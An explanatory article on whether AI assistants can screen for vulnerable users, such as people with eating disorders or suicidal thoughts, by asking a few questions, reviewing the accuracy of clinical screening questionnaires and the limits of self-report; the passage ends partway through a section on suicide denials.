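# Can Conversational AI Detect Vulnerable Users by Asking a Few Questions?

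## What it means to screen a user with a few questions

Screening means asking many people the same short set of questions to identify the few who need a closer look. Doctors and nurses screen for depression, harmful drinking and violence at home, often with a form that takes a minute or two. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can do something similar when a user makes a sensitive request. Under a rule called a gate, the assistant asks the user a few questions about themselves and uses the answers to decide whether and how to respond.

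Suppose a user asks an assistant for a plan for a five-day fast. The assistant first asks whether the user has ever had an eating disorder. If the user says no, the assistant writes the plan. If the user says yes, it talks about eating and health in general terms, leaves out the schedule and the numbers, and suggests a doctor or a helpline.

Parts of such a gate are already in use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, applies extra protections to users who say at sign-up that they are under 18, and its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists body image and disordered eating among the topics that call for extra care. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes the standing instructions that the model receives in the company's own apps. According to *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), once a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no specific numbers, targets or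 step-by-step plans for diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation. The fasting gate would restrict answers in the same way, but it is still unclear whether a question could identify the users who need that restriction.

### Why one request is safe for one person and dangerous for another

For healthy people, the evidence on a fast of this length is fairly reassuring. *Five‐day water‐only fasting decreased metabolic‐syndrome risk factors and increased anti‐aging biomarkers*, a trial of normal-weight volunteers, recorded no adverse events and concluded that the fast was safe for healthy subjects. A larger observational study, *Safety, health improvement and well-being during a 4 to 21-day fasting period*, followed 1,422 people who ate 200 to 250 kilocalories a day in a specialised clinic, and found that their physical and emotional well-being improved. Clinical staff monitored the participants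 in both studies, but a user following a chatbot's plan at home would not have that supervision.

A fasting plan that is merely unpleasant for a healthy user could worsen an eating disorder. The review *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction* advises that people with a diagnosed eating disorder, or with clinically significant symptoms of one, should generally avoid fasting. The reason varies with the illness. Restricting food is a core part of anorexia nervosa. In bulimia nervosa, a person may fast to make up for a binge. In binge-eating disorder, long deprivation and rigid rules may help bring on the loss of control over eating.

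A vulnerable user is someone who, because of a condition, a situation or their age, is at higher risk of harm from a response that is harmless to most people. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. Its example is close to the fasting case. Most people who ask how long a person can go without eating are curious, but the same answer could make things worse for someone with anorexia.

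Other conditions that matter are suicidal thoughts, addiction and psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. Help with ordering beer is harmless for most users but can harm someone with an alcohol use disorder. Looking for a hidden pattern in a string of coincidences can be a game, or it can strengthen a delusion. A question about what is dangerous in a home may come from a new parent or from a person thinking of suicide. Abuse by a partner is not an illness, but it can also make ordinary advice dangerous, such as advice to be open about wanting to leave. A minor may need protection from material that adults can decide for themselves whether to view.

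Questions will work better for some of these people than for others. A fifteen-year-old knows their age, but a person in a psychotic episode may be certain that nothing is wrong, and a person whose partner controls their life may never have considered it abuse.

Vulnerability also comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no screen doesn't capture. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and money. Another model then graded each answer for safety, first without information about the user and then with a profile of low, medium or high vulnerability. For highly vulnerable users, whose profiles combined several problems such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, the average grade fell from 5 out of 7 to 3. For users of low vulnerability, it held steady or rose. The study did not formally validate the grader against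 human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop appeared with all three models and in both subjects.

A single question also covers only one risk. The review *Beyond Diabetes* lists several reasons to rule out fasting or leave it to specialist supervision: pregnancy, underweight, insulin-treated diabetes, serious liver or kidney impairment, and current or past eating disorders. *Chrono-Nutritional Disruption as a Potential Modifiable Factor in Bipolar Disorder* adds current mania, some substance-use disorders, childhood and adolescence. A user on insulin can truthfully deny any eating disorder, receive the fasting plan and be seriously harmed by it.

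### The steps of the check

The exchange about the fast takes a few seconds, and an error can enter at every step of it.

Screening begins when a request prompts the assistant to ask a question. An assistant that reacts to the word "fast" may miss a user who describes a five-day fast in other words. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Claude in early 2026 through accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that Claude often asked users to confirm their age before sensitive conversations, but that similar prompts only sometimes led to an age check, with no clear pattern.

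Next the user has to understand the question and work out an answer. Survey researchers have studied this part since the 1980s, mostly with a model that Roger Tourangeau proposed in 1984. According to *A hybrid response process model for business surveys*, people understand the question, retrieve what they remember, judge whether it answers the question, and then report an answer, which they may edit to make it more presentable. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) reviewed how each step can add error and noted that his line of research had neglected people's motives and the social side of being asked.

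The fasting question causes problems at every step of this path. "Ever" may include something from twenty years ago. "Eating disorder" may mean a diagnosis to one user and a bad year at school to another, and someone who never saw a doctor may decide it doesn't count. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safer for Whom?* that people with eating disorders can experience their symptoms as progress towards a personal goal. A user who sees their symptoms this way would answer no in good faith.

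Other users know they have the condition but say no when asked, which is called nondisclosure. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues note in *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) that people with eating disorders often under-report their symptoms. The assistant sees the same "no" from both kinds of user. Clearer wording might help identify users who misunderstood the question, but it would probably do little to identify those who want the plan and can guess which answer will get it.

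The assistant then has to interpret the user's reply. A paper form has boxes to tick, but a user in a chat may write "not really" or "my mother thought so", or skip the question and repeat the request. Someone has to decide in advance whether such replies count as a yes.

Finally, a rule sets the response, which can be bad even when the user truthfully answers yes and the assistant reads that answer correctly. Wang and colleagues put 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with and without a short biography of the user. They graded the answers for seven kinds of harm taken from *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), a study based on interviews with 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates. One kind is generalised health advice, which would include an off-the-shelf fasting plan. When the biography mentioned an eating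 disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. But across all the biographies the three models averaged about 68 to 83, so telling the assistant about an eating disorder does not guarantee a safe answer.

### Measuring how well a question sorts people

In medicine, a short, fixed set of questions with a scoring rule is called a screening instrument. Researchers test it by comparing its results with a reference standard, which is a fuller assessment, usually a clinical interview, that they treat as the truth. Each person then falls into one of four cells, depending on the two results. This table uses invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, for 1,000 people who ask for a fasting plan, 100 of whom have had an eating disorder.

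| | Has had an eating disorder | Has not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers yes | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Answers no | 30 | 855 | 885 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the instrument flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, 855 of 900, or 95%. The base rate is the share of all people asked who have the condition, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, 70 of 115, or about 61%.

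Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the same 70 people in the numerator, but they can differ widely. As *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, researchers generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, whereas predictive values change with the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had a history of eating disorder and the question's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would produce about 7 true yeses and 50 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to roughly 12%.

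For the same reason, a predictive value found in a study rarely applies to an assistant. Researchers who recruit 100 patients and 100 healthy volunteers set the base rate at 50% themselves. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* warns against adding up the rows of the table when the sample is selected this way.

The likelihood ratio keeps the base rate out of the calculation until the end. It is the factor by which an answer multiplies the odds that the person has the condition. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* gives the formulas:

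- for a yes, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.70 ÷ 0.05 = 14
- for a no, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here 0.30 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.32

Before the question, the odds in the table are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A yes raises them to 14 to 9, which is the 61% from above, and a no cuts them to about a third of what they were. An answer with a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

The base rate of eating disorders among people who want fasting plans may be high. *Psychological and Psychiatric Consequences of Prolonged Fasting* cites surveys in which up to 38% of female college students who practised intermittent fasting met the full or partial criteria for an eating disorder. This figure is a poor estimate for an assistant's users because it covers one group and a milder kind of fasting, and includes people who met only some of the criteria. But it suggests that the general population is the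 wrong comparison.

### Detection, prediction and decision

The columns of the table can stand for different things. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* uses the same four cells for any "patient status", whether that is the presence of a disease or a death. Because the arithmetic is the same, it is easy to confuse a claim about one status with a claim about another.

Detection means determining whether a user has an eating disorder now, which an interviewer could do within a week. Whether the user will come to harm if they get the plan is a prediction, and nobody can check it without waiting. A woman who recovered from anorexia ten years ago has no current disorder, yet the fast may still be risky for her. A man with binge-eating disorder may receive the plan and never start it. Even if a question classified both of them correctly by diagnosis, the assistant would learn rather little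 about who will be harmed.

A screen's accuracy does not settle how an assistant should act on the result. Kempermann and colleagues had their grader weigh the likelihood of harm against its severity, so a small chance of grave harm can count for more than a large chance of mild harm. However, Wang and colleagues argue that refusing all questions about food and exercise treats ordinary concerns as illness and denies people useful guidance. Given the same uncertain positive result, an assistant could reasonably withhold a fasting plan but still provide a soup recipe.

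Screening mistakes matter less in a clinic than at a gate, because a positive screen in a clinic normally leads to a longer conversation with a professional, who can find out that it was a false alarm. In the fasting example, the user gets the restricted response after a yes and the plan after a no, with no further check.

### What "reliably" would have to mean

A reliable screening process misses few vulnerable users and wrongly restricts few others. Achieving only one of these is easy, because an assistant can refuse everybody or nobody. Developers already test for both mistakes. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, for example, describes tests of whether Claude asks clarifying questions and avoids both over-refusing and over-sharing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in tests on disordered eating, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 95.69% of risky requests and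 refused none of the benign ones, without the standing instructions used in the company's apps.

Those are good numbers, but Anthropic sorted requests rather than people. A request for a calorie target below the safe threshold is risky whoever sends it, but the right response to a request for a five-day fasting plan depends on the sender, so the request alone isn't enough to label it.

The test by In and colleagues comes closer to the measurement required for a gate. They pair each instruction with a user profile, then count how often a model refuses when the profile makes the instruction dangerous and how often it complies when the profile is harmless. If a refusal counts as a flag, these two scores are sensitivity and specificity. They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, so a model that refuses everyone, or no one, scores zero. But the models in this test were given the profile,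 while an assistant that asks a question has only the user's word. Anthropic acknowledges in its instructions to Claude that Claude cannot verify what users tell it.

A gate should therefore be judged by the sensitivity of the whole chain, from asking the question to acting on the answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant asks its question in 90% of the cases where it should, that 70% of the vulnerable users it asks say yes, and that it acts properly on 90% of those answers. The gate then protects about 57 vulnerable users in 100, and the other 43 get the fasting plan. A published accuracy figure for a questionnaire covers only the 70%, and usually comes from people who would not have been denied a fasting plan for answering truthfully.

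## How accurate short screening questionnaires are

The 70% sensitivity in the fasting example was invented. Clinical researchers have measured the sensitivity of short questionnaires for depression, suicide risk, eating disorders, harmful drinking, partner abuse and post-traumatic stress, mostly with patients who had agreed to take part in a study.

### How researchers validate a questionnaire

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), the most common depression screen in general practice, has nine questions about the past two weeks. They cover low mood, loss of interest, sleep, appetite, concentration and other symptoms of major depression, including thoughts of death. Patients rate how often each problem has bothered them, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 10 or more usually counts as positive.

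To test this rule, researchers give the form to people who have not already been identified as depressed. Within two weeks, an interviewer assesses the same people against the diagnostic criteria. The researchers use the two results to place each participant in one of the four cells, then calculate sensitivity and specificity. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, gathered individual data on 44,503 participants from 100 such studies. About a tenth of the participants had major depression. In the 47 studies with the most thorough interviews, sensitivity and specificity were both 85% at a cut-off of 10.

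Those were semi-structured interviews, in which a trained clinician can rephrase questions and follow up on answers. Other studies used fully structured interviews, which a layperson reads from a script. Against the scripted interviews, the sensitivity of the same form at the same cut-off was only 64%. Negeri and colleagues attribute the gap to the scripted interviews, which diagnose depression in a substantial number of people who don't have it. Many of these people score below the PHQ-9 cut-off, and each one who does is counted as a miss. Sensitivity therefore measures how well a form agrees with a particular interview, and two published figures can be compared only if they are based on comparable interviews.

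### Moving the cut-off

The cut-off of 10 can be changed. The table below takes the sensitivity and specificity that Negeri and colleagues found at five cut-offs and applies them to 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed.

| Total that counts as positive | Sensitivity | Specificity | Depressed people missed | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 98% | 53% | 2 | 423 |
| 8 or more | 92% | 74% | 8 | 234 |
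| 10 or more | 85% | 85% | 15 | 135 |
| 12 or more | 75% | 90% | 25 | 90 |
| 15 or more | 52% | 96% | 48 | 36 |

Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 5 finds 13 more depressed people but also flags 288 more who aren't depressed. Raising it to 15 instead wrongly flags 99 fewer people but misses 33 more who are depressed. A higher cut-off also makes a negative result less informative. A total below 5 cuts the odds of depression to about a twenty-fifth of what they were, while a total below 15 only halves them.

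The usual cut-off of 10 maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. According to Negeri and colleagues, there is no clinical reason to choose a cut-off that way, because the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The same applies to an assistant. If a wrong "no" could lead to a dangerous fast and a wrong "yes" only means that somebody doesn't get a meal schedule, a low cut-off makes sense even with hundreds of false alarms.

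If an assistant asks several questions, or one with graded answers, the developer can set the score that triggers the restricted response, and so adjust the balance between missing vulnerable users and restricting others by mistake. With only a yes-or-no question such as "Have you ever had an eating disorder?", the developer has to accept whatever balance the wording produces.

Very short questionnaires allow only coarse control over the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. The PHQ-2 consists of the first two questions of the PHQ-9, on loss of interest and low mood, and its total runs from 0 to 6. *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 Alone and in Combination With the PHQ-9* (Levis, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 67% at a cut-off of 2. At a cut-off of 3, the next possible score, sensitivity fell to 72% and specificity rose to 85%.

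To address this problem, the same analysis tested a procedure in which everyone answers the two questions and only those who score 2 or more go on to the full PHQ-9. It had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 87%, compared with 86% and 85% for the full form alone, and 57% of people could stop after two questions. An assistant could use the same procedure to spare most users the full questionnaire. A four-question version of the PHQ-9 also comes close to the original in accuracy. *Personalized PHQ-9 test length* reports a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 84% for the four-question version, compared with 76% and 87% for all nine questions in the same group of 7,850 people.

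 The comparison in *Personalized PHQ-9 test length using probability density estimation* draws on 20 studies, all with the English version of the form.

### Results by kind of vulnerability

Many hospitals screen for suicide risk with the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), four yes-or-no questions about recent wishes to be dead, recent thoughts of suicide and past attempts. A yes to any question, or a refusal to answer, makes the result positive, as *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* explains. The developers designed the ASQ for emergency patients aged 10 to 21, and a later study tested it with adults. The ASQ is quick enough for routine use. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* describes a US medical centre that completed 76,924 ASQ screenings in its first year of asking every patient aged 12 or over.

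The SCOFF, a screen for eating disorders, asks five yes-or-no questions about topics such as loss of control over eating, recent weight loss and whether food dominates the person's life. Two yes answers count as a positive result. *Eating Disorders in Adolescents and Adults* (Feltner, Peat and colleagues, 2022) pooled ten studies of the SCOFF in adults for the US Preventive Services Task Force. With a cut-off of two yes answers, sensitivity was 84% and specificity was 80%. With a cut-off of three, sensitivity fell to 69% and specificity rose to 90%.

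The AUDIT-C asks three questions about how often and how much a person drinks, and the AUDIT-3 asks only the one about heavy drinking on a single occasion. The pooled figures for both come from the meta-analysis *Psychometric properties of measures of substance use*. Studies use different cut-offs, and a one-point difference can change the accuracy. Among 300 Danish hospital patients in *Validation of the alcohol use disorders identification test*, raising the AUDIT-C cut-off from 4 to 5 lowered sensitivity for alcohol dependence from 100% to 87.5% and increased specificity from 73% to 82%.

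The HARK and the HITS are four-question forms that screen for abuse by a partner. Sohal, Eldridge and Feder (2007), in *The sensitivity and specificity of four questions (HARK)*, tested the HARK with women in London general practices. Its questions cover humiliation, fear, forced sex and physical violence in the past year, and one yes counts as a positive result, according to *Longitudinal trends in screening males and females for intimate partner violence*. The HITS questions cover how often a partner hurts, insults, threatens or screams at the person. *Domestic Violence Against Women During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes its scoring, and the accuracy figures below come from *Design and Development of a Suite of Intimate Partner Violence Screening*.

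The PC-PTSD-5 screens for post-traumatic stress disorder with five yes-or-no questions. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Acceptability of the Primary Care Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Screen* compared it with a clinical interview in 396 US veterans, 68 of whom had the disorder.

| Instrument | Screens for | Questions | Positive result | Tested with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
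| PHQ-9 | Depression | 9 | 10 points or more | Adults, 47 studies | 85% | 85% |
| PHQ-2 | Depression | 2 | 3 points or more | Adults, 48 studies | 72% | 85% |
| ASQ | Suicide risk | 4 | One yes or a refusal | Emergency patients aged 10–21 | 97% | 88% |
| ASQ | Suicide risk | 4 | One yes or a refusal | Adult medical and surgical patients | 100% | 89% |
| SCOFF | Eating disorders | 5 | Two yeses | Adults, 10 studies | 84% | 80% |
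| AUDIT-C | Harmful drinking | 3 | Varies | 45 pooled results | 87% | 84% |
| AUDIT-3 | Harmful drinking | 1 | Varies | 22 pooled results | 84% | 84% |
| HARK | Partner abuse | 4 | One yes | Women in general practice | 81% | 95% |
| HITS | Partner abuse | 4 | More than 10 points | General practice and emergency patients | 88% | 86–97% |
| PC-PTSD-5 | Post-traumatic stress | 5 | Three yeses | US veterans | 90% | 80% |

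A few fixed questions can sort people fairly well when they are willing to answer. Apart from the PHQ-2 at this cut-off, every instrument in the table identified at least 80% of the cases and correctly ruled out about 80% or more of everyone else. The number of questions seems to matter less than one might expect, since the AUDIT-3, with one question, did almost as well as the AUDIT-C, with three.

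The Columbia screener, another common questionnaire for suicide risk, asks about the severity of suicidal thoughts and about past suicidal behaviour. Daray and Grendas (2025), in *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts*, judged it by whether people later attempted suicide, so it is not in the table, which covers detection rather than prediction.

A good score reflects only what the questions ask about. *Design and Development of a Suite of Intimate Partner Violence Screening* notes that the HITS can miss sexual violence and controlling behaviour. A woman whose partner decides what she wears and whom she sees could answer all four questions truthfully and still screen negative.

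An assistant that asks only one question from a screening questionnaire can't expect the accuracy of the whole questionnaire. *Prevalence and correlates of disordered eating at a large state university* reproduces a short eating-disorder screen for primary care that asks whether the person has an eating disorder now or had one in the past, which is nearly the same question as the fasting gate. The screen also asks about secret eating, satisfaction with eating patterns and the effect of weight on self-esteem, and the result is positive if at least two answers are worrying. In the two studies that Feltner and colleagues found, it caught 97% to 100% of cases, with a specificity between 40% and 71%. These figures are for all the questions together, and a person who doesn't think of their problem as an eating disorder might screen positive through the other questions alone.

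### Why published figures are often too high

Many researchers choose the cut-off after seeing the data. They try every possible total score, pick the one that best separates the groups, and report its accuracy. In a small sample, that cut-off performs best partly by chance.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this error. They treated the 44,503 PHQ-9 participants as a complete population and randomly drew 1,000 simulated studies of 100 people from it. The "best" cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 across these studies, which overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With 1,000 people per study, the error shrank to 1.8 points, and it almost disappeared when the researchers fixed the cut-off in advance.

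Specificity hardly changed in these simulations, because most samples contain plenty of people without depression. But half of the 100 real studies had 28 or fewer depressed participants, and with 28, detecting one more or one fewer of them changes sensitivity by almost four percentage points. *Validation of the Finnish version of the SCOFF questionnaire among young adults* is an extreme example. Only nine participants with a current eating disorder had filled in the form, and seven of them scored two or more. That gives a sensitivity of 78%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

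Researchers can also choose the questions after seeing the results. The ASQ's developers started with 17 candidate questions and kept four, according to *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, and the 97% in the table comes from that development study. Later tests suggest that luck explains little of that figure. The adult study found a sensitivity of 100%, and an Urdu translation identified 94% of the people clinicians judged to be at risk. But the Urdu version's specificity was only 74%, and clinicians judged just over half of those who screened positive to be at risk, according to *Urdu-Language Translation and Validation of the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) Tool*.

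The choice of participants can distort the results more than the choice of cut-off. The original SCOFF study of 1999 compared 116 women with confirmed anorexia or bulimia to 96 students confirmed as healthy, and reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 87.5%. This design leaves out the people who are hardest to classify: those with mild or early symptoms, those whose illness nobody has noticed, and those who worry about food without being ill. In a multiethnic sample of the general population, *Validation of the SCOFF questionnaire for eating disorders* (2015) found a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 93.5%.

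An assistant's users probably resemble the second sample more than the first. Some will have a diagnosis, but others will have symptoms they have never mentioned to anyone. *The use and misuse of the SCOFF screening measure over two decades* (Coop, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes the SCOFF as a tool for raising suspicion that a person might have an eating disorder. Deciding who receives a fasting plan is a more demanding use.

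Studies may also include people already in treatment, who don't need screening. When Negeri and colleagues restricted their analysis of the PHQ-9 to people with no current diagnosis or treatment, sensitivity at the usual cut-off stayed the same and specificity rose from 85% to 89%. Researchers had expected including patients in treatment to inflate sensitivity, because they thought such patients were easy to detect. These patients had apparently been producing false positives instead, perhaps because some still had symptoms but no longer met the full criteria for depression.

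Some studies check a short questionnaire against a reference standard that contains the same questions, which makes agreement easier. *AUDIT, AUDIT-C, and AUDIT-3*, a study in Namibia, compared the AUDIT-C with the full ten-question AUDIT, which begins with the AUDIT-C's three questions. A person who understates their drinking on the short form also does so on the long one, so the two agree. At a cut-off of 3, the AUDIT-C had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 78%. Among US veterans, the same cut-off had a sensitivity of 90% for alcohol abuse or dependence but a specificity of only 45%, according to *Brief Mental Health Disorder Screening Questionnaires and Use with Public Safety Personnel*. The overlap in questions can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups also differ in many ways.

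Even a well-measured accuracy figure may not hold for other people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Primary Care PTSD for DSM-5 Screen (PC-PTSD-5)* reports that in a second group of 519 veterans, the screen had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 85%, but specificity was 60% among those with a drug use disorder. Vulnerabilities tend to occur together, so a form used as a gate may work well for people with one problem but raise many false alarms among people with several.

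Across 27 validations of the PHQ-9 in sub-Saharan Africa, sensitivity ranged from 27% to 95%. Part of that spread must come from differences in cut-offs, which *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* lists as ranging from 4 to 15, and part from chance. Some groups have no accuracy figures. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* notes that nobody had validated the ASQ in American Indian and Alaska Native populations, although the health service in that study was already using it. Staff there had documented a completed ASQ for only 63% of the patients, which limits how many at-risk patients the questionnaire can identify.

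### People who conceal the condition twice

Larger samples and fixed cut-offs would correct most of these errors but would not help with nondisclosure, because the reference interview also depends on what people say. A clinician can probe, notice hesitation and return to a question, but if a patient firmly denies suicidal thoughts, the clinician will usually have to record none.

For a person who has the condition, there are four possibilities:

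| | Tells the interviewer | Hides it from the interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports it on the form** | Counts as a correct positive | Counts as a false alarm |
| **Hides it on the form** | Counts as a miss | Counts as a correct negative |

When someone hides a condition on the questionnaire but discloses it in the diagnostic interview, researchers correctly count a missed case, which lowers the published sensitivity. If the person hides it in the interview too, researchers wrongly count them as not having the condition, which raises the published specificity.

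Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have the condition, and 30 of them conceal it from both the form and the interviewer. The form flags 63 of the other 70. The researchers know of only those 70 cases, so they report a sensitivity of 90%, when the true figure is 63%. They also believe the form missed 7 cases, when it missed 37, and they can't discover the mistake from their data.

As long as everyone who deceives the interviewer also answers no on the form, the correction is simple:

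true sensitivity = published sensitivity × share of people with the condition who are open with the interviewer

Validation studies supply the first number on the right-hand side but not the second.

The problem is worse when the reference standard is another questionnaire. The 97% for the ASQ comes from a comparison with a longer self-report form about suicidal thoughts. Sohal and colleagues checked the HARK against a 30-item questionnaire about abuse, which the same women filled in. They also excluded women who had come with another adult or with a child over four, a sensible precaution because a partner or child might have learned of the answers. The 81% is therefore weak evidence about women whose partners never let them go to the doctor alone. An assistant has no way of knowing who is sitting next to the user.

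### Checking answers against records and blood tests

Researchers can get around some of this by using evidence that doesn't come from the person. A relative may know about symptoms that a patient denies, and a medical record may contain an old diagnosis. They can also wait and see what happens to the person.

Researchers took this last approach with the ASQ in *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, searching health records for later suicide-related emergency visits and matching the screening results with state death records. A positive result helped predict a combined outcome of later suicide-related visits and deaths by suicide. *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* gives the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, as 6.8 when staff screened everyone and 4.8 when they screened selected patients.

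The ASQ looks much less sensitive, however, when it is compared with later events instead of another questionnaire. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* cites a study of 15,003 young people in which the ASQ flagged 77% of those who returned to the emergency department for a suicide-related reason. In a later study in the same department, it flagged 67%. Specificity was about 85% in both studies.

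The drop from 97% can't all be attributed to concealment. A teenager may truthfully answer no in March and be in crisis by June. Records also miss anyone who goes to a different hospital or to none, and a yes may lead to help that prevents a later visit, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Between a quarter and a third of the young people who later came back had screened negative, but follow-up can't show how many of them were hiding something when they answered.

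Alcohol leaves traces in the body, so laboratory tests can check self-reported drinking on the same day. *Identification of Alcohol Use Prior to Major Cancer Surgery* compared the AUDIT-C and a detailed interview about recent drinking with blood and urine tests in 94 patients. The two self-reports agreed more closely with each other (correlation 0.75) than the laboratory markers did with the interview (0.55 to 0.65). This pattern could mean that some patients understated their drinking both times or that the laboratory tests were imprecise.

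Alcohol tests give conflicting evidence about whether patients report their drinking honestly. One blood marker, phosphatidylethanol, was never positive in a patient whose interview had been negative, which suggests that these patients were honest. But it also missed 44% of the patients who reported drinking, so it could have missed some who lied. Another marker was positive in 62% of the patients with a negative interview, which is far too high to treat every positive result as a false denial. No blood test can detect a past eating disorder or a violent partner, so studies can only check those denials against records and other people's accounts.

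## How often people at risk say no

Researchers can check people's answers about suicidal thoughts against cause-of-death records. They take people whose earlier answers or medical notes show whether they had expressed such thoughts, identify those who later died by suicide, and calculate what share of them had expressed none. The best-known figure is about 60%. It includes people whom nobody asked, people who answered truthfully and became suicidal later, and people who misread the question, so the share who lied is smaller.

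### Suicides without earlier suicidal thoughts on record

The 60% comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by a team led from UNSW Sydney. The team pooled 71 studies covering 4,669,303 people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Fifty-eight of the studies followed current or former psychiatric patients, and the other 13 covered groups such as general practice patients, soldiers, prisoners and the general population. The team treated expressed suicidal thoughts as a positive test for later suicide and calculated how well the test worked.

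| | All studies | Psychiatric patients | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41% | 46% | 22% |
| Specificity | 86% | 81% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Expressed thoughts multiply the odds of suicide by | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| No expressed thoughts multiply the odds by | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The last two rows are likelihood ratios calculated from the sensitivity and specificity above them. They are rough, because the team pooled those two measures separately, but they show that a no lowers the risk of suicide only a little. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients in a psychiatric service will die by suicide over some period. Among those who express no suicidal thoughts, about 13 in 1,000 will still die by suicide. Outside psychiatry, a no lowers the odds even less, by about a fifth, whereas a yes raises them more than fivefold.

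Across the studies behind these averages, sensitivity ranged from 0% to 97%, with the middle half between 25% and 67%, and specificity ranged from 28% to 100%. The team estimated that 58% of the variation in sensitivity was associated with the proportion of people in a study who had expressed suicidal thoughts. When more patients express such thoughts, that group includes more of the people who will die by suicide and also more of those who won't, much as a lower cut-off on the PHQ-9 catches more depressed people and raises more false alarms. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found suicidal thoughts in 76% of emergency presentations to a psychiatric service and 33% of non-emergency referrals. Thoughts that common can't single out the few patients who will die, and their association with suicide was very weak.

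The positive predictive value looks worst of all, because only 1.7% of the people who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide, over an average of about nine years. A hospital deciding whom to admit may see the other 98.3% as false alarms. But an assistant needs to notice users who are suicidal now, and most of the 98.3% presumably were suicidal when they said so. The 41% likewise measures how well an earlier statement predicts a rare death, often years later, rather than how well a question detects present suicidal thoughts.

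### Missing records and actual denials

The pooled studies don't support a claim as specific as the one in the meta-analysis's press release, Cambridge University Press' *Suicidal thoughts not a reliable warning of suicide*, that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal thoughts when doctors ask them in the weeks and months before their death. Only 19 of the 71 studies used a structured method to assess suicidal thoughts. The other 52 relied on clinical judgement, and most studies didn't make clear how anyone had reached that judgement. A patient could therefore count as a no because a doctor never asked, or asked and wrote nothing down. The average follow-up was nine years, so many of the assessments also took place long before the last weeks and months.

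*Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* reports that only 24% of the people in its Swedish study who died by suicide had any note of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in their non-psychiatric hospital records from the last two years of life. About a third saw a doctor in non-psychiatric hospital care during their last month, but most of those patients' records contained no assessment of suicide risk. It would be wrong to count the remaining 76% as people who denied suicidal thoughts, because a missing note may mean that nobody asked.

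Berman's *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment* comes closer to what the press release described. Berman examined the records of 157 patients who had died by suicide to see how they answered when a clinician last asked about suicidal thoughts. Two-thirds had denied them, and half of those patients died within two days. Some may have entered a new crisis after answering, but it seems unlikely that all of them did. The patients who denied suicidal thoughts also closely resembled those who admitted them in their diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances. Because all 157 patients died, the study can't show how much a denial lowers a patient's risk. That would require knowing how many surviving patients gave the same answer.

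### When the no was true at the time

Everyone who fills out the PHQ-9 gets the same question about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves in the past two weeks (item 9), so we know they were asked. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* followed 391,492 patients of the US veterans' health system for up to two years. Of the 310 who died by suicide, 222 (72%) had answered "not at all" on their most recent form.

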